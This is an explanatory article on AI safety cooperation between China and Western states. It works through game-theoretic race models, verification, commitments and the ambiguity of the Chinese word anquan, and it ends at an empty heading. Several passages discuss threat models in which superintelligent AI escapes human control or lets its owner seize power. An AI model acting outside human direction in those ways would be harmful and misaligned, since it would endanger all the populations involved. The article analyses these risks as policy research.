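# Cooperation on AI safety between China and Western states: races, verification and commitments

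## What is the cooperation problem between China and Western states over AI safety?

Cooperation on AI safety between China and Western states covers joint efforts to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, from shared research and warnings about accidents to proposals for a joint halt. The dangers come mainly from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and from superintelligence, AI that would greatly exceed human ability in nearly all domains. Many researchers fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and nobody can correct them. That would harm both China and the United States, whichever had built the system. Both therefore have a reason to slow down for safety, but each fears that the other would use the time to pull ahead.

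In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that the ban would give China an enormous advantage if American companies stopped and the Chinese company Alibaba carried on. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, dispute the think tank's conclusion.

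An official in Beijing could make the same argument with the countries reversed. It is less clear whether anyone there does. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington has so far appeared to promote the story of a race to superintelligence. But a government that doubts that story can still be unwilling to be the only one holding back.

A mutual slowdown in AI development would not require China and Western states to work together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses "coordination" for parties that pursue a common goal separately and in parallel, "collaboration" for parties that pursue it jointly, and "cooperation" for both. A mutual slowdown would be coordination, while a joint safety test, like the one British and American government institutes have run,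 is collaboration.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The table below uses the payoffs that *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives for the general game, and labels the two choices "restrain" (slowing down) and "race" (pressing on). Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

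| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| United States races | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets 1 by doing the same and 1.5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets −0.5 by showing restraint and 0 by racing. Racing is better by 0.5 in either case, and China faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 0, although each would get 1 if both showed restraint. Mutual racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own.

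In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate if the other does and to defect if it does not. The AI race would fit this description if racing carried such a risk of disaster that a state would rather not race against a rival who was holding back. Dafoe and colleagues' payoffs for the stag hunt are these:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
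| United States races | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Mutual restraint is now a Nash equilibrium, because a state that broke it would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a state that restrained itself alone would get −1.2. Which equilibrium the two states reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

How confident would a state have to be? Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, state the general condition. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is then the better choice if

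p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a is the payoff from mutual restraint, b from restraining alone, c from racing alone and d from a mutual race. With the trust dilemma's numbers this becomes p − 1.2(1 − p) > 0, so the United States should restrain once it puts the chance of Chinese restraint above about 55%. If the loss from restraining alone were 0.5 instead of 1.2, anything better than one chance in three would do. In the prisoner's dilemma no degree of confidence suffices, because racing stays 0.5 ahead at every value of p, including certainty.

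Diplomacy can do much more in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a state that announces restraint and expects the other to believe it has good reason to follow through. In a prisoner's dilemma, the announcement changes nothing, and only different payoffs or a binding promise will help. Researchers disagree about which dilemma the United States and China face.

Political scientists also describe a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make another less secure, and the other's response leaves both worse off. American export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines abroad, are meant to protect an American lead, but they also give China a reason to build up its own industry. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ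 measures how intense the rivalry is. If ψ is 0.5, a Chinese gain of 10 units lowers American security by 5 units, even if China intends no threat. Under this formula, a state that pauses while its rival continues must lose security. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe that strikes both states, so this result is more or less built in.

### Three obstacles

Most research on the problem deals with one of three obstacles: each side has incentives to race, neither can check what the other is doing, and neither can bind itself or its successors to an agreement.

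Incentives depend partly on the winner's advantage, which is how much better it is to reach advanced AI first than to see the rival do so safely. They also depend on the capability gap, or how far one side leads the other, because a close race makes neglecting safety more tempting. Askell and colleagues list five things that favor cooperation: confidence that the other will cooperate, large gains from mutual cooperation, small losses from cooperating alone, small gains from exploiting the other's cooperation, and heavy losses when nobody cooperates. They were writing about companies, and argued that drug makers, who also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of their failures. No regulator has authority over China and the United States, so they would have to create such pressures themselves.

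Even if two governments both wanted restraint, they would need verification, a way for each to check that the other is keeping an agreement. Bucknall and colleagues point to Cold War precedents, including a joint experiment by the United States and the Soviet Union on methods for verifying nuclear agreements. For AI, verification might include checking compute, the processing power used to train or run the systems. Poor information is also dangerous when there is no agreement. Xiao (2026), writing at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents.

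A credible commitment is a promise that the other side has reason to believe, because breaking it would be discovered or would hurt whoever broke it. A state can solve the prisoner's dilemma by credibly promising to restrain itself if and only if the other side does the same. If its rival made this promise, China would have to choose between mutual restraint, worth 1, and a mutual race, worth 0. An unconditional promise fails because China could get 1.5 by racing against a rival committed to restraint. Companies can write a conditional promise into a contract and go to court, but states have to rely on weaker devices, such as reputation, repeated dealings and steps that are hard to reverse.

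Leaders find it even harder to bind their successors. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the main part of Biden's AI policy, within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025. The order was domestic law, not a promise to China, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask how long an AI agreement signed by an American president would last. Americans have a similar worry about China, because no independent court could hold its leaders to a promise they no longer wanted to keep.

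Political scientists have long attributed such failures mainly to problems of information and commitment. Dafoe and colleagues cite work on the causes of war, including James Fearon's, which holds that rational parties fail to cooperate only if they lack information or cannot commit. On this view, the prisoner's dilemma is a commitment problem, because both players know everything relevant and would sign a binding contract if they could. In practice, the two obstacles overlap. A conditional promise is of little use to a state that cannot observe whether the condition holds. And if each side could detect a breach within weeks and respond in time, neither would need much trust that the other's next government would keep the agreement.

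### The actors

Governments can make agreements, but companies build most frontier AI. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's British-based laboratory, DeepMind, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The US government has since moved away from joint governance. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

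China's Cyberspace Administration leads on AI controls and standards. Seventeen Chinese companies have endorsed a set of safety commitments, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Scientists and former officials founded the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as a counterpart to Western governments' AI safety institutes. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) single out three of its leading figures: Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. How freely such people can act is disputed. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) stresses that the Communist Party's goals for AI seriously constrain individual companies and scientists.

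The EU matters mostly as a lawmaker. The European Commission set out options for binding rules in a 2020 white paper, and the AI Act followed in 2024. Britain hosted the first major international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and runs a government institute that tests frontier models.

Scientists also meet in track-two dialogues, where experts from rival countries talk without negotiating for their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run one since 2019. Yaqi Li's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) finds that American participants have little contact with the security experts who brief Congress, while their Chinese counterparts are closer to the state. This gives the Chinese participants more influence at home but makes it harder for Western partners to know whether they speak for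 themselves.

Most of the literature nonetheless reduces these actors to the United States and China. Both Chinese and Western writers call them the two leading AI powers, and Roussel and colleagues defend a two-player model because so much of the necessary computing infrastructure and talent is concentrated in those countries. Having only two players also keeps the mathematics simple. But such a model treats each country as a single decision-maker, though a president cannot simply choose how cautious every laboratory will be, and it leaves out Europe and Britain.

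### Where the field came from

Economists and game theorists model races, computer scientists work on tools for checking compliance, and China specialists read documents that most Western analysts cannot. International relations scholars study crises and war, and they disagree about the remedy. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is driving companies to cut corners. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence arrives, when governments may misjudge one another, and suggests that faster development could stabilize relations.

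In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018), then at Oxford, wrote that scholars had paid "negligible" attention to the AI revolution. He proposed research on what is technically possible, how politics will shape it, and what institutions would be ideal. He wrote that catastrophe could come from lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman AI at odds with human values, or a slow erosion of values under competition. His agenda included headings for race dynamics, ending a race and verification. A year later, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, described corner-cutting on safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each expects to do better by defecting. They acknowledged that their analysis assumed at least a moderate advantage for whoever came first, and that AI might offer none.

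Two research agendas from 2020 extended the study of cooperation from people to machines. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, asks how to avoid conflict between powerful AI systems and draws on international relations, behavioral economics and decision theory. Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed a field of "cooperative AI" around four abilities: understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. They contrasted it with alignment research, which tries to make a machine do what its human principal wants. Cooperative AI concerns several principals who want different things, as two rival states do.

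None of this work covered China in much depth. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), working in Cambridge and Beijing, argued in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* that misunderstanding does more to undermine trust between East and West, relative to real disagreement, than people often suppose. For instance, widely reported American figures for China's public investment in AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten. Language makes the ignorance uneven, since Chinese researchers usually read English but few Western ones read Chinese. They also argued that people can agree on a rule for different reasons, as Buddhists and Western liberals can both support human rights. Critics of that idea reply that such rules may be too vague to mean much. The paper draws on a workshop and a set of examples, which show that misunderstandings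 exist but not how much of the mistrust they explain.

### The word *anquan*

One source of misunderstanding is the term "AI safety" itself. English separates safety, the prevention of harm in general, from security, which usually implies an adversary. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both, as Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains, so translators have to decide how to translate it. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper has "AI Security" in its title. The English version of *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from the Chinese standards committee TC260, has "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, gives both words in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

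An English reader who sees "AI safety" in a Chinese document may therefore think of loss of control when the text is about something else. The report Ding translated, from a government-linked research academy, covers failures to align AI with human values alongside black-market hacking tools and floods of low-quality AI-generated posts. The academy also runs an *anquan* benchmark for AI models, which in April 2024 included tests for power-seeking and hostility to humanity. Ding found that an update a year later, under the same name, reported only hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. The word can also cover political control. China Media Project argues that some of what the Chinese state means by safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

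The opposite mistake is to read "security" as a sign of military rivalry when the Chinese author means that a product should work reliably. Western usage can also confuse Chinese readers. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and Li interprets similar American changes as a shift in focus from a shared danger to an advantage over rivals. But the old and new British names are identical in Chinese when translated with *anquan*.

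The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has produced a partial remedy, a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The two institutions published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Li notes that there is still no mechanism for bringing the glossary's definitions into the work of the American government's standards body.

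## Why would rivals cut safety to win a race?

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma give each side only two choices, restraint or racing. But a developer that races also chooses how careful to be, for instance how many months to spend testing a model before using it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society*, 2016) models how much care rivals would take if each wanted to finish first. Its most surprising result is that the danger can grow when rivals learn more about each other's abilities. This matters for any plan for China and the United States to share such information.

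### A race to finish first

In the model, n teams, which can be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

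Suppose the United States has a capability of 0.7 and China 0.6, and both choose a safety level of 0.9. The United States wins by 0.1, with a 10% chance of disaster. But China could overtake it by cutting its own safety level below 0.8. The number μ measures how much capability counts compared with cutting safety. A reckless team can overturn any lead when μ is 0.1, but few when μ is 10.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". It equals the winner's advantage as a fraction of the gap between victory and disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a team with e = 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. A team with e = 1 regards them as equally bad.

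In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard the task was. Since all teams are equally ignorant, they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is ε × es/μ. The cost falls in the cases where the team would have won anyway, because its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That happens with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

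es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least as large as en, cutting never pays and s stays at 1.

Suppose there are two teams, with μ = 1 and e = 1. At a safety level of 0.8, a team that gives up one percentage point of safety gains 0.8 points of expected payoff and loses 0.5, so both keep cutting. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal and the risk of disaster is 50%. Because both cut by the same amount, each still wins the race half the time. Each now expects a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept full safety.

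Halving enmity to 0.5 removes the risk, because s is then exactly 1. But 0.5 is right at the threshold, and an enmity of 0.6 brings the risk back to 17%. With e = 1, adding a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and spreading the same total over more firms shifts it toward speed.

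Governments can do little about μ, which depends on the technology, but they can reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by the winner to give away part of its gains. Suppose the winner gives up half, and both sides value that half at 80% of what it would be worth to them as outright winners. By their formula, an enmity of 1 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.56, and the risk in the two-team example falls from 50% to 10%. They had companies in mind, and they recognize that a winner might become powerful enough to break the pledge, a worry that is at least as serious for a state with a decisive lead.

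### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Suppose instead that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Its best choice is then s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. Low safety costs a team something only if it wins, and a weak team seldom does. Averaged over all possible winners, the risk of disaster is

1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)]

as long as μ is below en − e + 1. Above that, strong teams reach full safety and the risk is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ]. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of half its capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the risk is 67%.

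If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the leader's margin over the next team, Δ. The second team can win only by setting its safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level, and that would be worth s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. It therefore leaves the leader alone if s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level, or 1 if Δ/e is larger. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader accepts a 90% risk of disaster to keep its place. When μ is at least e, the average risk is

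1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ].

The table gives the risk of disaster with two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team without this information cannot conclude that it is weak and has little to lose, or that a rival is close behind.

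When capability counts for a lot, as in the bottom row, it is safer for teams to know only their own strength (private information) than everyone's (public information). With private information, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires both teams to be weak, while with public information it is enough for the teams to be close in strength. When enmity is low, public information is much safer, because a small lead is enough to keep rivals from challenging the leader. Private information stays dangerous even at an enmity of 0.1, because a weak team that took more care would mostly let even weaker and less careful teams win.

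Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise teams to share information about capabilities when enmity and the weight of capability are low, and otherwise to keep it to themselves. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. For China and the United States, the advice would cover exchanges of information such as unpublished test scores or the dates of planned training runs. It does not cover sharing safety methods, which could make both sides' systems safer without showing who is ahead, or checking whether a state is keeping an agreement, because the teams in the model have no agreement to keep.

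### When luck matters

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

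Luck makes corner-cutting less attractive, because a small gain in score no longer guarantees victory. It also affects whether public information is riskier than private information. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information was riskier only when m was above about 6. Below that, it was safer, because states that learned they were far apart in capability competed less. Complete ignorance was at least as safe as private knowledge throughout. So the warning against sharing capability data applies to hostile rivals only when luck plays little part in the race.

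Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields and high when a technology improves on an existing one. They use the atomic bomb to show how it can rise. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942, American officials could forecast how long the work would take, and they spent heavily to finish it sooner. If AI progress now comes mainly from applying more compute to known methods, the AI race is more like the atomic bomb race in 1942 than in 1939, and exchanging capability data is more dangerous than it would have been a decade ago.

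The same article gives Cold War examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles but kept the real number secret. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect. It showed publicly that the two countries were close, and Washington hurried to catch up.

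These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. The United States went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 in 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead, when the model predicts less racing. The article also counts South Africa's secret nuclear program as a race with a small gap, although the superpowers it was hiding from had built their first bombs decades earlier.

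Rivals can also trade information. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees to stay out of one dangerous technology. Such a pact can be self-enforcing if the laggard gains more from the discoveries than from racing. If China were behind, it would have to accept second place in the technology that both governments want most.

Safety warnings can also reveal who is ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would defend against it. Advanced projects produce such findings more often, so even a warning without performance data may lead a rival to conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. Laboratories that are ahead therefore withhold warnings more often. Paying them to report produces more warnings, but over a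 wide range it also makes each warning more likely to cause a rival to speed up.

Ding's opening example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity program soon afterward, though public records cannot show whether the announcement changed its plans. In Ding's model, there is still a reason to welcome warnings. If a laboratory's only reward for warning others is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn them only when the protection outweighs the extra racing. Adding a confidential channel alongside the public one also reduces how much each public warning leads rivals to chase. But the incident channel between Washington and Beijing cannot hide a warning from the rival, because the rival receives it.

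### When unsafe play spreads

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams calculate their best move. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) assume instead that teams copy whoever is doing well. They use evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads through a population when its users earn more than others.

In one model of the race, there is a fixed number of rounds, with a small benefit in each round and a large prize at the end. SAFE players pay for precautions and move at speed 1. UNSAFE players skip them and move at a higher speed, v, but with probability p a setback wipes out everything they have earned. Some players always choose SAFE, some always choose UNSAFE, and others start with SAFE and then copy their rival's last move.

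When the prize is large and near, it outweighs everything the players earn along the way. Suppose two safe players each get a payoff of 1 per round. Two unsafe players finish v times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p, so each gets v(1 − p) per round. An unsafe player racing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so the unsafe player gets 2v(1 − p) and the safe player gets almost nothing.

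The players are better off if all are safe when 1 > v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/v. But safe play spreads only if it does better than unsafe play against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires 1 > 3v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3v). If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast (v = 1.5), the two thresholds for p are 33% and 78%.

When the risk is above 78%, safe play spreads without regulation. Below 33%, unsafe play spreads and also gives the players higher payoffs, so enforcing safety would leave them worse off. Regulation helps between these thresholds, where unsafe play spreads although everyone would gain from safety. At a risk of 60%, for example, two safe players get 1 each and two unsafe players get 0.6 each, but a lone unsafe player gets 1.2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, a lone unsafe player gets only 0.9 and would do better by playing safe like its rival.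 This is a trust dilemma, but unsafe play still spreads because a lone safe player does so badly. With five teams instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%.

Han and colleagues give different advice when the prize is far away and the benefits of each round matter more. In their standard example, each round brings a benefit of 4 and taking precautions subtracts 1. Without monitoring, players who copy their rivals can hold off unsafe play once the risk of a setback passes 25%, but the population would earn more from unsafe play up to a risk of 50%. Between those figures, the players are more cautious than is best for the population, so Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking.

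That conclusion depends on measuring welfare as the players' average earnings, which leaves out everyone outside the race. In an extension, a setback also destroys some or all of the safe rival's earnings, and the thresholds for a near prize do not change. But a safe player who has lost the race has almost no earnings left to lose. The model fits a failed product better than a loss of control, so its case against regulation should not be applied to catastrophes that harm everyone.

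The results also assume that every player is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the same race on networks in which a few players have many connections and most have few. Unsafe play became much rarer, and regulators could concentrate on the few well-connected players. This is encouraging for an industry with many firms but has little bearing on a contest between two states.

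In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as these models predict. They had 338 online participants play a similar race in pairs, each as a company. A safe move advanced it by one step and an unsafe move by 1.5, and the race lasted at least five rounds. A winner who had played unsafe throughout faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of losing all its earnings, depending on the group.

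Neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses was supported. Participants were no safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis, the researchers found that players copied each other's recklessness. In a level race, players who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of playing unsafe next if their rival had just played unsafe. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who fell behind played unsafe more often, but after a safe round this link was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Two unsafe players also earned twice as much per round as two safe ones, and a setback never hurt the rival, so the game offers some evidence about how competition feels but very little about how governments would treat a shared catastrophe.

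### How far the assumptions hold

Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which each team chooses its safety level once. They suggest that real rivals might reach the same levels through a series of small cuts, each made in response to the last. But rivals who can respond to cuts can also respond to restraint, and in models of races over time, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals keep making choices as events unfold.

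They also give every team the same enmity, although Washington and Beijing may fear each other's victory to different degrees. Suppose that, in their no-information case with μ = 1, one side has an enmity of 1 and the other 0.5. The more hostile side then chooses a safety level of about 0.68. The milder side chooses about 0.78, although it would have chosen full safety against a rival like itself, and the risk of disaster is 28%. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that a state that minds a disaster a great deal takes less care against a reckless rival than against a cautious one. They assume that democracies mind disasters more, based on research about casualties in war, which is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders regard AI.

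Another simplification is that only the winner can cause a disaster, though two states that both test dangerous systems can each cause one. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk too, both sides take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If both sides' safety counts equally, the risk in the two-team example rises from 50% to 75%.

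*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that most models in this field also assume that the winner takes everything. An enmity of 1 takes this to the extreme by making a rival's safe victory exactly as bad as a disaster. That might describe a government that expects to be conquered. But an enmity of 1 is hard to defend if the disaster is human extinction, which would kill the loser's citizens along with the winner's. Anyone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as a rival's victory, when both are compared with winning, has an enmity of 0.1.

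Such low enmity makes the race safer, but the risk of disaster is still 39% if each side knows only its own strength. Sharing capability data would cut it to 10%. States that fear disaster far more than defeat therefore have the most to gain from openness. Researchers disagree about whether fear of disaster can also stop a race. Roussel and colleagues argue that it can when losing control would be worse than losing the race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that once a winner-takes-all race is under way, the risk of a disaster that would strike both sides equally does not affect the decision about when to deploy.

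## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

Tan's finding gives mathematical support to the common argument that each state has to race whatever the other does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that no arms control agreement on superintelligence would be stable, because a state that fell months behind might never catch up and because breaking out of the agreement would be too easy. In 2026 the commentator Hunter Ash argued that AI differs from nuclear weapons, which countries can build without using and which keep the peace through the threat of retaliation. Building an AI that may escape control, Ash argued, is the same act as "firing" it, and a state that kept to a ban would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built a superintelligence and controlled it. Ash concluded that holding back makes sense only if the chance of doom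 is well above 50%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents both arguments and disputes them.

In Tan's model, the state that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π it keeps control of its AI and gains V, while the other state gets nothing. Otherwise both suffer ruin, D. The expected payoffs are

first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever πV > I.

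Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 50% and D is 1,000. Going first is worth −460 and going second −500, so going first is better by 40. If ruin were ten times worse, going first would still be better by 40. With the original D, a state with no rival would wait until V exceeded 1,020, but a state in a race would go ahead at any V above 20. Tan calls the range between 20 and 1,020 the "suicide region", and it grows as ruin gets worse. In a nuclear standoff with the same numbers, a state would strike first only if V exceeded 1,020, because holding fire keeps it safe.

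But Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given and compares only going first with going second. The model therefore shows only that racing is the best reply to racing, which is also true in a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing must also be the best reply to restraint. If a state could count on its rival to hold back, it would choose between −460 for deploying and 0 for holding back too.

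### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. But they argue that these assumptions imply a race would be extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

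The first is war. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. China could also steal the technology, which would erase the American lead. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, which would be hard with such a large project. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

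The second danger is loss of control. An AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to defeat every army and every other AI system, and that speed would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. The third danger is that whoever controlled such a system could also overpower the rest of their own country, so an American victory might end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back if the other did. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will too. They infer that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

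Another of their examples gives much less reason for optimism. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about survival will then go ahead, and would stop only if it were at least 90% sure of Chinese restraint. Adding the risks of war and of a domestic takeover makes stopping more attractive. If they raised the total risk of racing to 30%, the United States would need to be only 70% sure. So the dangers of racing have to be larger than the chance that the rival will race anyway, not just "non-negligible", as Katzke and Futerman put it.

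The chance that China builds superintelligence may depend on what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American restraint would be the safer choice if it cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5%.

The LessWrong post gives a simple test for which game the states are playing. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes, which is worth 0. A state that builds alone always wins the race but has a probability q of losing control. It is tempted to build if

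(1 − q) × gain from winning > q × harm from losing control.

If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, q has to exceed 50% before the temptation disappears, a threshold close to Ash's figure. The threshold falls to 10% if losing control is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above these levels, the game is a trust dilemma. The harm from losing the race matters only when the rival is building, so it does not affect these thresholds, which are for a state whose rival holds back.

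Roussel and colleagues also cite Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, for the view that the race is a trust dilemma, but Young makes the weaker claim that well-designed institutions could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which mutual cooperation is stable. Under Young's plan, members of a consortium would share their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and the consortium would exclude members that broke the rules. As the shared pool grew, members would lose more by leaving. Young admits that a laboratory might train a small model below the detection limit and then scale it up quickly. The plan would also require the United States, which restricts even the sale of chips to China, to hand over its best models.

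### A model that contains both games

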